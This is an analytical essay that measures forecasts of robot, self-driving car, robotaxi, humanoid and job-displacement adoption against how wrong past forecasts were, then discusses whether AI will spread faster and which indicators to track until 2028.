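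The result also depends on which past forecasts are used. The two highest results come from forecasts made in 2013 and 2014, before the Chinese boom and while the IFR was still adding Chinese makers to its count. Without them, the range is 590,000 to 880,000 and the middle value falls to 730,000. Another boom on that scale would be hard to produce by 2029. India is growing fastest, but four more years at 27% would add only about 17,000 robots a year. Reaching 1.2 million would take roughly four more years of 20% growth in China and a doubling everywhere else. The narrower range seems the better guide for planning, though forecasters in 2013 would also have had good reasons to rule out the boom that followed.

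### Partly autonomous cars in 2030

Goldman Sachs forecasts that up to 10% of new cars sold worldwide in 2030 could be Level 3, meaning they drive themselves until they signal for a person to take over. Any lower share would fit "up to", so a useful test has to treat 10% as the forecast.

No forecast of Level 3's share of sales has reached its target date, so the closest substitute is how late self-driving cars have been relative to earlier forecasts. The delays range from at most three years for Mercedes's Level 3 system to at least six for Nissan's city-driving cars. Goldman expected Level 3 cars to make up 1 to 2% of sales in 2026. Going from the midpoint, 1.5%, to 10% by 2030 requires growth of about 61% a year. If sales follow that path one year late, the share in 2030 will be about 6%. If they follow it three years late, it will be 2.4%.

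A five-year delay would put the 2030 share below Goldman's figure for 2026. That is possible if the 2026 figure was too high, but it mainly shows that a delay in launching a product is a rough guide to how fast it sells afterwards. A range of 2 to 6% is a reasonable correction, though it is more certain that the forecast should be lowered than by how much.

Goldman has already cut its 2030 forecast for Level 3 cars, which had been about 12%, and lowered its forecast for Level 4 from 3.5% to 2.5%, citing technology, regulation and business models. It also raised its 2027 forecast for Level 2 and Level 2+ cars, which the driver must supervise, from 24% to 30%. Its 2040 scenarios put Level 3 and above at 60% of sales in the optimistic case and close to 40% in the less optimistic one. Neither scenario allows for delays as long as those of the past decade.

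Robotaxi forecasts can be tested sooner. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) forecasts a worldwide fleet of about 1 million in 2030 and 6 million in 2035, up from roughly 7,000 in 2025. The fleet would have to grow by 170% a year until 2030, then by an average of 1 million vehicles a year until 2035. S&P Global Mobility, however, expected total sales of fewer than 800,000 in 2035.

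### A billion humanoids

Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts more than 1 billion humanoid robots in use by 2050, about 90% of them in industrial and commercial work, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s. Nobody has scored a 25-year forecast for a comparable machine, but the growth of older technologies offers a rough comparison.

Makers shipped more than 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026), so about 15,000 were probably in use at the end of that year. Reaching 1 billion would require growth of 56% a year for 25 years. The stock of industrial robots grew 23% a year, from 3,000 in 1973 to 750,000 in 2000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *IFR Press Conference* (2016). The number of American mobile phone subscribers grew about 43% a year between 1987 and 2000, far faster than forecasters had expected.

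| Growth borrowed from | Rate a year | Humanoids in 2050, starting from 15,000 in 2025 | Starting from 70,000 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, 1973–2000 | 23% | 2.5 million | 9.5 million |
| American mobile phones, 1987–2000 | 43% | 120 million | 400 million |

The last column allows for about 54,000 shipments in 2026. All four results are well below 1 billion, but the highest is 160 times the lowest, and starting one year later multiplies them by more than three. The results are a good reason to doubt the forecast of 1 billion, but they vary too much to support another number.

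Short-range forecasts of humanoid shipments have instead been too low. Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting 14,000 shipments in China, doubled that to 28,000 in January and raised it to 50,000 in June, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026). If 50,000 is right, the original forecast was 72% too low. The bank also expected a humanoid in a rich country to cost about $150,000 in 2028 and $50,000 in 2050. The Chinese maker AgiBot already earns at most $31,000 per robot, though many of its machines may be simpler than those Morgan Stanley had in mind.

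Goldman Sachs has barely changed its forecast for humanoid robots in 2035. *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026) forecasts that Korean companies will make, or supply parts for, 412,000 humanoids that year, 30% of the world total. That implies a total of about 1.4 million, the same as the bank forecast in 2024. Its analysts think the main obstacle is a shortage of physical data for training the robots, which accumulates only as robots are put to work.

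### Jobs in 2030

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) forecasts that 170 million jobs will appear and 92 million will disappear by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. It attributes only 11 million of the gains and 9 million of the losses to AI and information processing. Nobody counts displaced jobs, so the errors in the Forum's earlier totals are unknown and can't be used to correct this forecast.

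The forecast covers 1.18 billion workers, so its net gain of 78 million jobs is about 1.3% a year, close to the pace at which American employment grew from 2014 to 2024. Nearly half of the gain, 35 million jobs, is in farm work. The forecast could therefore come true whether AI changed the labour market a lot or hardly at all. The employers behind it also change their minds quickly. In the 2023 edition they expected moderate growth in jobs for graphic designers, but two years later they ranked the occupation just outside the ten fastest-declining.

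Forrester has published enough editions to show how much its estimates change. In 2017 it forecast that automation would displace 17% of American jobs, or 24.7 million, within ten years. Forrester's *Automation Will Take 11 Million US Jobs By 2032* cut that to 7% over a decade. Its *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* now puts losses at 6.1%, or 10.4 million, over about five years. Per year, the forecasts went from 1.7% of jobs to 0.7% and then to 1.2%. The next forecast could easily be half or double the current one, so 5 to 20 million is a fairer reading than 10.4 million. That range is based on how much Forrester's forecasts have varied and doesn't measure how wrong they have been.

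### Is AI different?

If AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies, corrections based on robots and self-driving cars will make forecasts of AI adoption too low. One reason to expect faster spread is that AI is easier to distribute. A factory robot needs floor space, fencing and an engineer, and self-driving cars spread only as people replace their old cars, but a company can give a chatbot to all its staff in a day. About half of American employees already use AI at work at least occasionally.

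Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents a question. By comparison, Goldman Sachs expects the extra cost of equipping a truck to drive itself to fall from $125,000–150,000 to $35,000–40,000 by 2035, a decline of about 13% a year.

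AI's abilities have grown quickly as well. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index began. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The odds of success, the measure behind the S-curves in the previous section, rose 27-fold in those 13 months. Another 13 months at the same pace would bring the score to about 95%.

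Sceptics can accept all these figures and still expect slow adoption, because cheaper AI lowers only part of the cost of using it. Suppose a task costs $10 in AI fees and $50 in staff time to prepare the material and check the result. A 13-fold fall in the fees cuts the total from $60 to about $51, a saving of 15%. At a score of 41.3%, about four in ten projects match a professional's work, but a client still has to check every project while the failures are hard to spot.

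Reorganising a company also takes longer than buying software. Forrester reports that clients often come to it after a chief executive orders them to replace a fifth of the staff with AI, and that nine times out of ten they have no mature AI application to do the work. Forecasters have made this mistake before. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but the Mayo Clinic has since increased its radiology staff by 55%.

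Self-driving cars are the sceptics' best precedent. Those forecasts also relied on fast technical progress, but the first large services came more than a decade after the early demonstrations. The comparison is weaker for office work, because people can throw away a bad draft but can't undo a crash. It is stronger for AI agents that send payments or change records without asking, because their mistakes take effect before anyone checks them. Companies that use such agents also have to settle who is liable, as carmakers did with Level 3 driving automation.

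The case for a break with the past is therefore strongest for the number of people using AI and weakest for the number of jobs it replaces. Falling prices and better models directly speed up use, but job losses also depend on decisions by managers, customers, courts and regulators, which have not sped up 13-fold. The robot industry doesn't seem to expect a break either. The IFR says AI is making robots more capable and cheaper to deploy, yet its forecast for 2029 implies growth of less than 8% a year, down from 11% in 2025.

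### What to watch until the end of 2028

Figures for use, profit and cost are more informative than capability scores, which won't settle the argument alone because sceptics also expect them to rise. Several forecasts imply 2028 values for use, profit and cost.

| Measure | Latest figure | End of 2028 if AI breaks the pattern | End of 2028 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| American businesses using AI (Census Bureau) | About 25% | 57% or more | About 35% |
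| Companies reporting any effect of AI on profit (McKinsey) | 37%, flat | Over half | Still about 37% |
| Robotaxis worldwide | 7,000 in 2025 | About 140,000 | 50,000 or fewer |
| Cost per mile of a driverless truck in the US | $8.56 in 2025 | About $2.64 | About $5.60 |

The Census Bureau's measure would reach 57% if the odds of use doubled every year, and 35% if they grew by 28% a year, the rate in McKinsey's company survey. The robotaxi fleet would number 140,000 on a steady path to Goldman's forecast of one million in 2030, and 50,000 if it followed that path a year late.

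Goldman's forecast for driverless trucks is precise and can be tested early. Goldman expects them to match the cost of human drivers in the United States in 2028, at about $2.64 a mile, and to reach $2.03 in 2035. That would put nine-tenths of the ten-year fall in cost in the first three years. If the cost fell by the same percentage each year to reach $2.03 in 2035, it would still be about $5.60 in 2028. McKinsey's respondents don't expect driverless trucks to be viable until 2032.

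Productivity is a better early sign of job losses from automation than layoff announcements, because companies may blame AI for cuts they make for financial reasons. Forrester's *Only 6% Of Jobs In The US Will Be Automated By 2030* (2026) argues that productivity would have to accelerate significantly for AI to replace people on a large scale. Producing the same output with 6.1% fewer jobs over five years would add about 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which should be visible in official statistics by 2028.

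Another sign would be falling employment among experienced workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. So far the relative fall has been among workers in their early twenties. A recession would make either result hard to interpret, because the relative employment of young workers in these industries also fell in earlier downturns.
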